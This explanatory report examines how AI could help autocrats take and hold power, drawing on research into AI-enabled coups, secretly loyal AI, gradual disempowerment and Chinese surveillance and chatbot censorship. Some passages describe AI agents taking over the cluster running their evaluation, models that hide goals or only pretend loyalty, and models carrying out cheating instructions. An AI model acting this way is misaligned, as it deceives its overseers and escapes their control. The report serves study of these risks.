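In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), the political scientist Gunitsky and the security technologist Schneier argue that AI offers rulers two ways out of the trade-off, which are watching subordinates more closely and replacing them.

China has tried using software to monitor its officials more closely. An anti-corruption system called Zero Trust cross-referenced more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The software seems to have worked, and its success may have provoked the resistance. The state still needed the officials it had caught, and they had enough influence to get the system switched off. Better monitoring makes individual officials easier to punish, but it doesn't reduce the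 state's need for officials as a group.

Replacing workers with AI removes people who could protest against a ruler. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. Two and a half years later Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people and that AI had generated their faces and voices.

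Some governments have larger plans. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. It is unclear how much of this either government will achieve. Democracies are automating too. In a Guardian essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration.

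### Do machines refuse less often than people?

Replacing an official with AI removes a check on the ruler only if the AI is more likely to follow orders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small sums of money.

In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants made the reports themselves. Others had simple software report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

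| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the software | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The figures were nearly the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues think the dial had such a large effect because it let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. A minister who tells a system to minimise unrest, and doesn't ask how, would be in a similar position.

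The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than the human. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted. Both kinds of agent were nearly always honest when asked to be, but they differed when the instructions called for cheating as much as possible.

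The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which 35% of the earnings people reported went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax game. People also asked AI for slightly more cheating in the tax game, intending it to declare 83% of their income on average, compared with 85% for a human agent.

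Even after a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models complied with most requests to cheat in the die task. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but only when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instruction, and a user who wants to cheat won't add it. In a further experiment, participants who could see agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and picked fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest people. Still, 74% of those who had tried both delegating and doing the task said they would rather do such tasks themselves.

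These experiments don't measure how many soldiers would refuse an unlawful order. Soldiers spend years learning to obey and may go to prison if they don't, so they may refuse less often than the human agents, who were strangers on the internet whom nobody could punish. But many people who would misreport a die roll would not shoot at a crowd. The experiments do show that most people were somewhat reluctant without being told to be, whereas someone had to add that reluctance to the models.

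Köbis and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear whether today's models would refuse more often. In their study, the three newer models were harder to restrain than GPT-4, the oldest. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted its instructions, while rival models of about the same generation followed them. Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on what its developer wanted than on how new it is.

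### A state that doesn't need its workers

A ruler who replaced officials with obedient software would still depend on the people whose work pays for the state. Oil has already weakened that dependence in some countries. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives on income from resources and hardly needs to tax its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in that position.

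Suppose a country spends $5 billion a year on schools, which raises its workers' output by $30 billion. If the state takes 30% in tax, it gets $9 billion back, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will fund them. If AI then does nine tenths of the work, the same schools add $3 billion to output and return $0.9 billion in tax, so this ruler closes them. Drago and Laine expect the same reasoning to apply to public health, courts and anything else that pays for itself by making people more productive.

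Oil states vary more than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced, arguing that those who feared a revolt shared the money.

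If that is right, a society can survive losing the power to withhold taxes as long as its people can still revolt, but losing both powers is much more dangerous than losing either alone. Drago and Laine doubt that people would keep the power to revolt, since AI could help a regime spot nearly every threat early and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising.

Norway offers some hope, because it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen, and remains one of the world's most stable democracies. But it had been a democracy with honest, capable institutions for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that institutions need to be strong before the money arrives.

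AI differs from oil in ways that mostly make the problem worse. Oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop its people's skills, and pumping it takes workers. However, the intelligence curse is still a forecast. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, far below the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

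Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of leverage, which they call gradual disempowerment, that can happen without anyone planning it. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI saves money, and a country that doesn't automate falls behind those that do. Elections continue, and public services may improve. But politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing ones mean. Protests stop working once the state no longer needs the protesters' cooperation.

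The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on them, and one that pays their living has a hold over them. (This seems right as far as it goes, though pensioners live on state payments in many democracies and politicians are rather afraid of them. Pensioners can vote, and they also have working children.)

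Gradual disempowerment need not end in the autocracy this report's other sources imagine, because the people at the top may lose control too. Each AI system could do exactly what its operator asked while the systems' combined effect drifted away from what anyone wanted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far. The scenarios also assume, more doubtfully, that people who still vote, strike and pay most of the taxes will let the change go through. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between firms and between states will be too strong for them to resist. Norway's handling of its oil wealth suggests that a determined democracy can withstand such pressure, but oil never replaced Norway's soldiers or civil servants. Carvalho, who expects that elites who no longer needed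 the masses would try to undo reforms such as public education, treats this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, which is probably fair.

### The engineers behind the machine

Gunitsky and Schneier believe that a ruler with AI would still depend on other people. Engineers would have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work would be too technical for the ruler to check. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors but auctioned off the throne in AD 193.

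Digital praetorians could bring down a ruler just by delaying a warning. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler would rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and recognition systems that filter camera feeds. If the engineers who run these systems had made a deal with the challenger, they could delay the alerts by a few hours.

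The coalition arithmetic supports them. Say our ruler replaces his 100 officers with ten engineers. If any of 1,000 people could do the engineers' jobs, he must pay them about $2 million each, or $20.2 million in all, slightly less than the officers cost. If only 20 people could do the jobs, he must pay about $3.3 million each, or $33.3 million in all. His coalition is then a tenth the size but costs half as much again as the officers did, because the engineers are hard to replace.

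This may be why Russia has treated its programmers so gently. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It needed only some of them but couldn't know which, so it tried to keep them all. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* guesses that the most effective countries will settle on thousands or tens of thousands of exceptional AI engineers, led by a few dozen or a few hundred powerful people in technology.

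Most autocracies can't build the best systems and will have to rent them. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the giant data centre that the Emirates are building in Abu Dhabi. Rulers have hired foreign guards for centuries because foreigners have no family ties to rival factions. A foreign AI supplier has the same advantage, but it answers to its own government. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model three days after its release. As Schneier recounts, the company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

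As AI takes over more programming, a ruler may soon need far fewer engineers to keep a system running. Once the AI can repair, retrain and test itself, he won't have to bribe engineers to maintain it, as Roman emperors bribed their praetorians to protect them. But people will have built the system, and he can't verify for himself whether it obeys him or them. The engineers' power would then be greatest just before he stopped needing them, and they might well foresee this.

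Suppliers would probably keep their power longer. An AI system that can rewrite its own software still runs on chips and electricity, and very few countries can make advanced chips. An autocrat who imports them depends on the sellers until machines can also make them in the autocrat's own country.

### Seeing is not enforcing

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) raises a different objection, about the police rather than the engineers. AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but a regime still rules by coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Even if a camera identifies everyone at a demonstration, someone still has to arrest them.

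Better surveillance could even make this harder. If software flags ten times as many suspects, the police have ten times as many visits to make, and an officer might quietly ignore any order to make one. Many of the suspects will also be innocent because, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains, a system set to miss fewer real opponents raises more false alarms. Zero Trust fits Lian's argument because it found the corrupt officials, but other officials then had to decide what to do about them.

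A regime can use the same software on its enforcers and punish those who hold back. That should work against a few shirkers, but it works less well when a whole unit refuses, as in Moscow in 1991, because the ruler then needs a second unit willing to act against the first.

Robots that could arrest, guard and shoot people would remove the problem, because Lian's argument depends on the enforcers being human. The robots would have to be very capable. A drone can kill someone, but controlling a country also requires searching homes, running prisons and telling a riot from a funeral.

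But a ruler could escape much of the problem well before then. He only needs enough machines to defeat any unit that turns on him, even if they can't do everything his police do. Officers who know that a mutiny will fail have much less reason to start one, and most of them will probably go on making the arrests themselves. Strikes could also lose their force because AI workers might replace the strikers, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out.

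The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. Clerks, censors and intelligence analysts work mostly with information, so software can probably replace them before robots can replace soldiers. A ruler who automated his ministries first would get rid of thousands of people who might obstruct him, but he would also become more dependent on his generals.

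## How could a controlled superintelligence produce an autocracy?

A ruler whose software has replaced his clerks still needs his generals, and probably the engineers who keep the software running. A superintelligence that obeyed him could do the work of both. The argument that this could end in autocracy has four premises:

1. AI can do the work that seizing and holding power requires.
2. AI does what its operators intend.
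3. Only a few people are operators of the most capable AI.
4. Existing checks on power need many people to take part, or work only at human speed.

If all four are true, a few people could rule everyone else, and the existing checks probably wouldn't stop them. But someone would still have to want to seize power. In their Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think some leaders would consider it only if they saw a clear opportunity. The people with that opportunity, though, would include heads of government and the leaders of AI companies, who tend to be more ambitious than most.

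### Who rejects which premise?

People who see AI as a "normal technology" doubt that it will do much of a state's work soon, because institutions are slow to adopt new tools. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a 50% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that it will do so in less than three. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way.

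These are one writer's guesses, but even a long delay might not slow an autocrat. He needs AI only in the army, the police and a few ministries, not in half of all offices, and he may be able to order those institutions to adopt it. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but thinks competition with a rival power could easily rush them into it.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, doubts that AI will obey its operators. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks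 the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Even if he is right, a coup could come first. Forethought points out that plotters might use AI that only pretended to be loyal, and could rule until it turned on them.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition. This is an objection to fears of a machine rebellion, but it does not weaken the argument about autocracy. The essay also accepts that governments and criminals could use AI to do terrible damage.

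Critics also dispute the premise that only a few people are operators. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that a ruler would still depend on his engineers. Power in general is also fairly widely spread. According to Hadshar's article *Extreme power concentration*, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. Control of the best AI is much more concentrated, because only a few organisations build it and a small number of people lead them.

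Existing checks might work better than the argument assumes, though Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026), doubts that written rules alone would be enough once a state could run on robots and taxed data centres. Ball leads a team at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion.

The speed of AI development is a separate problem. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview by ECPS, a centre that studies populism, Davidson warns that self-improving AI could compress decades of technological development into a few years. If ten years of change happened in one, a court that took a year to strike down a decree would leave it in force through a decade's worth of change. Hadshar is hopeful about repairing the checks on power. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that their designers could draw on centuries of thought,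 and she wants several branches of government to have the best AI.

### Loyalty to one person

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup much easier. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one leader rather than the law or an institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because officials and the public will press for military and government AI to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and Forethought imagines how they might get such systems in a company, an army and a government.

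The company wants AI to replace its senior engineers, and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The AI will therefore carry out instructions that are unethical but legal, including some that could later help someone stage a coup.

The army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is no time for a long argument. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will obey some of his illegal orders.

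A popular president announces that AI will do much of the executive branch's work and must put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

The head of state in the army scenario may only want a chain of command that works, and nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive. Human soldiers face the same conflict between law and orders, but each decides individually, and some will refuse to obey. A thousand robots running the same model would probably all make the same choice, so one training mistake could affect the whole force.

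In the government scenario, AI could weaken resignation as a form of protest. An official who resigns today leaves the president with a job to fill, and if enough officials resign, the work stops. If AI can take over their jobs at once, the work continues and the president has fewer officials who might resist.

### Loyalty that nobody can see

AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law or the public while covertly serving one person or group. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, but a spy fills only one position, while developers could build an entire AI workforce from a few compromised systems.

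Forethought thinks this danger is greatest inside AI companies. In its main example, a chief executive has already replaced most of the staff with AI that obeys only him. He tells it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him too, and no human employee ever has to know. That generation helps build the one after it, and eventually an army buys a descendant of these systems.

Researchers have demonstrated models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them, but this doesn't show that a hidden goal would survive a long series of new models. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing on a secret loyalty intact and undetected, the loyalty would have a 59% chance of surviving five generations. A plotter would also find it hard to check whether his plan had worked, since a loyalty he could easily confirm might also be easy for an inspector to find.

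This route therefore requires better control of AI than a coup with openly loyal robots does, but it could let the plotter defeat institutions that are working properly. Even if a parliament insisted that military AI obey the law and inspectors tested it, the army could still end up with systems that obey someone else. Forethought expects detection to be especially difficult if the company's technology is far ahead of the inspectors'.

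### Having the best AI to oneself

The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. A company's leaders might keep their newest system to themselves on the grounds of security, or because it is more useful to them for research than as a product.

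Forethought calculates how large a workforce such people might command. If an AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, a company could afford to run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of it by 2030. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. If AI needed a thousand times more computing power than a brain for the same work, there would be 5 million to 50 million workers. That would still be an enormous staff for a conspiracy, which has usually had to rely on a few trusted people. The copies could look for weak points in a constitution, plan a campaign against a rival, and advise a head of state on which AI to install in the army. Exclusive access could therefore help someone gain the other two kinds of advantage.

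Forethought considers the risk serious even with several companies building advanced AI, though it thinks the risk would be significantly higher with only one project. It expects AI that can do AI research to widen the leader's advantage. Suppose one company builds such AI three months before its closest rival, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival builds it too, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival then also speeds up, and is still only three months behind by the calendar. Whether it can restrain the leader depends on how much the leader can do in those three months.

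Competition also restrains a head of government less than it restrains a company. If five companies sell AI to the same president, no company has exclusive access to advanced AI, but the president may be able to use all five systems.

### A coup with few soldiers

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought notes that some ordinary coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters stopped the rest of the army from intervening.

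In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which officers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Suppose an officer would lose nine times as much by joining a failed coup as he would gain by joining a successful one. He should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 90%. Most officers therefore wait for others to act first, which can cause a plot to collapse.

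Robots loyal to the plotters of a coup would fight without waiting to see which side was winning. If they seized the capital at the start, human officers might conclude that the coup had succeeded and decline to fight for the government. The plotters would then need only enough robots to convince the army that resistance was hopeless, far fewer than they would need to run the country.

Forethought describes two ways a group could get the machines it needs to seize power. It could use AI to develop and build its own weapons, without human workers who might report it, or it could hack autonomous weapons the army already has. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that a hostile foreign government might find a way to make another country's military AI loyal to it.

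Physical limits make it difficult to build an army in secret. Even if a superintelligence designed a new drone in an hour, someone would have to find the metal, power and factory space to make thousands of them, and neighbours and tax inspectors might notice. Cheap robots would make production easier. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd (2025) that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But mass production takes time and would probably involve many suppliers.

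Hacking existing weapons avoids most of these limits, but it only works against an army that depends heavily on machines, and no army does as of December 2026. A country that kept human crews in charge of most of its weapons would be much harder to capture this way, though it might worry about falling behind countries that didn't.

### A president, a company, or both

A leader who is already in office may not need soldiers. *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how elected and unelected leaders could use AI to undermine any challenger, for example by using surveillance and law enforcement against the opposition. Each step might have some legal justification, which AI could help find. Forethought expects a system with legal skills far beyond a human's to be good at spotting gaps in constitutional safeguards.

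This route is slower than a coup and gives opponents more chances to respond, but no obvious moment to do so. Every officer and judge would see tanks outside parliament as a sign that they had to choose a side, but they would not see a new software contract for the interior ministry that way.

A company leader would find it much harder to take power. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the forecaster nonplus (2026), says this is mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the danger and could intervene. In June 2026, the US showed that a government can intervene quickly when it restricted Anthropic's Fable model within days of its release.

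The objection is strong as long as the government knows what the company is doing and wants to stop it. A secret loyalty would keep the government from knowing. If the company allied with the head of government, the government would not want to intervene, and nonplus considers such an alliance one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

A company with the best AI and a head of government could each remove the main obstacle the other faces. The company has no legal authority or police force, and the head of government can't build the best AI. They don't always cooperate, however. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of how the risks of concentrated power will appear in practice.

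The partners would also have good reason to distrust each other. The president could nationalise the company once he had what he needed, and the company's leader could have made the AI loyal to himself from the start. Forethought warns that a successful plotter could replace even his closest allies with AI. Anyone invited to join such a plot should therefore ask what will happen to him afterwards. This risk may be one of the better protections against a coup, provided that the people a plotter needs understand it before they help him.

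### An autocracy that overtakes its rivals

An existing autocracy has no independent courts or free elections to get past at home. It could extend its rule by pulling so far ahead in AI that other countries could not resist it. This is the other route that nonplus considers most likely. The danger could also start in a democracy. Forethought argues that if one country gained extreme dominance through AI, a successful coup there could give the plotters effective control of the rest of the world.

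Economic growth alone would take years to produce that kind of dominance. Suppose a country earns a fifth of the world's income, and AI makes its economy grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The country would reach half of the world's income in about six years and 90% in more than fifteen. Other countries would see this happening and could copy the technology, form alliances or cut off supplies.

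New weapons could matter sooner, because a country doesn't need half of the world's income if it can disable its rivals' armies, including their nuclear weapons. Whether it can depends mainly on how fast AI can improve, which nobody knows. *My AI Opinions* expects a shortage of computing capacity around 2028, and says AI's self-improvement could "fizzle out completely" because of that shortage or become extremely fast.

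In a chip shortage, a country that controlled the supply could keep its own data centres running while its rivals waited. This currently favours the United States and its allies over most autocracies, but it also makes who governs the United States more important.

### Elections that decide little

Unlike the routes so far, one that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, might leave ordinary politics looking normal for a long time. In this scenario, AI has made people richer, and elections go to whichever candidate offers the nicest benefits. Voters are happy with the arrangement, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what to invest in, and shapes what people hear and believe.

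This differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where even the people at the top may lose control, but the two could begin in the same way. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs and income. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers and increase profits further.

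It is debatable whether Hadshar's scenario is an autocracy. Rich and contented voters who leave foreign policy to others have not necessarily lost the power to change it. Many people in today's democracies pay little attention to foreign policy. The scenario would be a badly run democracy if a majority could still overrule the oligarchs, and an autocracy with elections if it couldn't. Dean Ball similarly writes that people can be on the way to disempowerment even if they continue to vote.

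It may be many years before anyone runs the test. People who are growing richer have few reasons to defy those making them rich, and by the time they have one, they may no longer be able to strike or withhold taxes.

The view that AI will spread like a normal technology is much less reassuring about a slow drift into autocracy than about a coup. If adoption takes 30 years, a plotter can't take others by surprise, and a leading country's rivals have time to catch up. But a slow drift doesn't depend on surprise. Slow adoption would give voters more time to notice and respond, and would also make each year's change smaller and easier to accept.

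### How likely is any of this?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the risk, while company leaders acting alone account for about 8 percentage points.

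The numbers come partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a large question into smaller ones can make a forecaster's reasoning more consistent and let other people see where they disagree, but it doesn't add evidence. Small changes in the inputs can also change the answer a lot. If a route has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24%. With a 60% chance for each step it is 13%, and with 80% it is 41%. Few people could say with confidence which of these inputs is right for an event that has never occurred. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges around the estimates are wide.

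*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, makes a more general objection. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to them. For most other risks it can point to a tested method, but it can't do so for human extinction from AI. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of autocracy.

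That is a good reason not to base a law on the 23% figure, but a weaker reason to ignore the routes, because people can examine them without agreeing on any number. Breakthrough Journal, which is skeptical of such probabilities, also recommends looking carefully at the actual pathways to catastrophe.

The 23% figure also assumes that superintelligence is developed and that its developers can control it. If someone puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 80%, and the chance that developers could then control it at 50%, the overall chance of autocracy from these routes is about 9%. However, the estimate covers only control over humanity's future by fewer than 25 people. A president who used AI to become dictator of a single country wouldn't count unless his power extended much further, and neither would a ruling party with 500 powerful members. The chance that AI helps to create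 an autocracy somewhere must therefore be higher than the chance that it gives such a small group control over humanity's future.

The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total. If heads of government are a greater danger than company leaders, giving a government more power over AI companies could reduce the smaller risk and increase the larger one. Amodei, who has an interest in this argument because he runs one of the companies, made a similar point to CBS in September. In an exchange quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said that one government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expects would take years to set up.

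## What has AI done for autocracies so far?

The routes to autocracy in those forecasts depend on AI that nobody has built, but autocrats have used simpler systems for years. Chinese police forces were buying facial-recognition software by 2013, so researchers can check whether places that bought a lot of it had less unrest afterwards.

### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

The strongest evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 9,267 episodes of local unrest that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

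Police bought more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

This makes it hard to tell whether the software worked. If police buy the most AI in the most restless places, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which the police can't choose. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and poor visibility helped predict whether a prefecture would have some too. The researchers calculated how much unrest to expect from each prefecture's weather, then tested whether the weather mattered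 less where police already had more AI. In their basic estimate,

unrest = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A) + other terms,

where W is how favourable the weather was to unrest and A is the police's existing stock of AI, both in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock of AI, one extra unit of W raises unrest by 0.92. With a stock one standard deviation above average, it raises unrest by only 0.69, which is a quarter less. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

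Better governance in the places that bought AI probably doesn't explain the result, because AI purchases by public hospitals, schools and banks had no comparable effect. Accounting for police hiring also hardly changed the result. The margin of error is a bigger problem. By the usual 95% standard, the true reduction from AI in the basic estimate could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. The method also measures only unrest that depends on the weather, and people who would stay at home in a thunderstorm may be easier to deter than people who protest because their employer hasn't paid them.

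Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. An AI company that won its first security contract in a restless area produced about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, many of them for ordinary businesses. Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime pays for more AI. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

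*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a more detailed study of cameras presented in August 2026, helps explain why cameras alone did so little. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but some protests seem to have moved a little further away, and the number of cameras in a city made no reliable difference to its total number of protests. Cities with more facial recognition did have fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The researchers think this is because police who can identify people by their faces can stop the organisers before a protest grows. That explanation is plausible, but the citywide link between facial recognition and fewer protests is a correlation.

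### Who visits the suspects?

Someone still has to act on what the cameras detect, the last-mile problem that Lian described. In Chinese cities, much of this work is done by grid workers, local staff who each look after a small group of households. According to SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes*, they regularly visit people the authorities consider a threat to stability, and can lose pay if they neglect their duties.

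The state now watches these workers too. Their phones track their movements, and they have to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 government contracts to study this kind of monitoring, and found that cities had fewer protests after introducing it (*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, Population Studies and Training Center, 2026).

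Zhang probably goes too far in believing that China has solved the problem of agents who shirk, since a photograph proves that a grid worker went to a building but not that he asked the right questions. Still, the grid workers' case suggests that monitoring can work on people with little power. Zero Trust, the anti-corruption software, failed because the officials it caught could get it switched off, and a grid worker has much less influence.

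AI has reduced the number of people needed for censorship. Chinese internet users once got round automatic filters by writing "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that companies employed thousands of moderators to catch such jokes, and that AI can now recognise puns, sarcasm and upside-down text by itself. Human moderators now mostly train the software and decide the hardest political cases.

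### Censorship inside chatbots

A chatbot can also withhold information before anyone can share it. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 AI services had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025.

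In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

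The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so it doesn't seem to come from a general weakness in the Chinese models. The model that refused least, ChatGLM, also came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this evidence doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals. Developers have since replaced the tested models.

Censorship can inconvenience people who have no interest in politics. Jennifer Pan told Truex that she was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' trip to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong. The whole chat disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times.

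State media can also affect foreign chatbots. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found that, in a large public collection of Chinese web pages that developers use for training, about 1.6% of documents shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. There were 41 times as many of these documents as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

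To test the effect, the researchers gave an open model extra training on articles the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed a similar tilt, giving answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, when the question was in the country's own language, models were more favourable to governments that controlled their media more tightly.

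Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to seek it. It could let a regime shape the answers of AI models made by companies it doesn't regulate. But neither study tested whether the friendlier answers changed anyone's mind.

### Can other governments buy the same control?

Chinese companies sell much of this technology abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a company became about three times as likely to start exporting after its first security contract in an area with unrest. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a 2026 essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, lists Myanmar's military junta and the governments of Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines among those interested in such systems. They think the danger is greatest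 in countries that are only partly autocratic, which never built a surveillance state like China's and can now buy parts of one ready-made.

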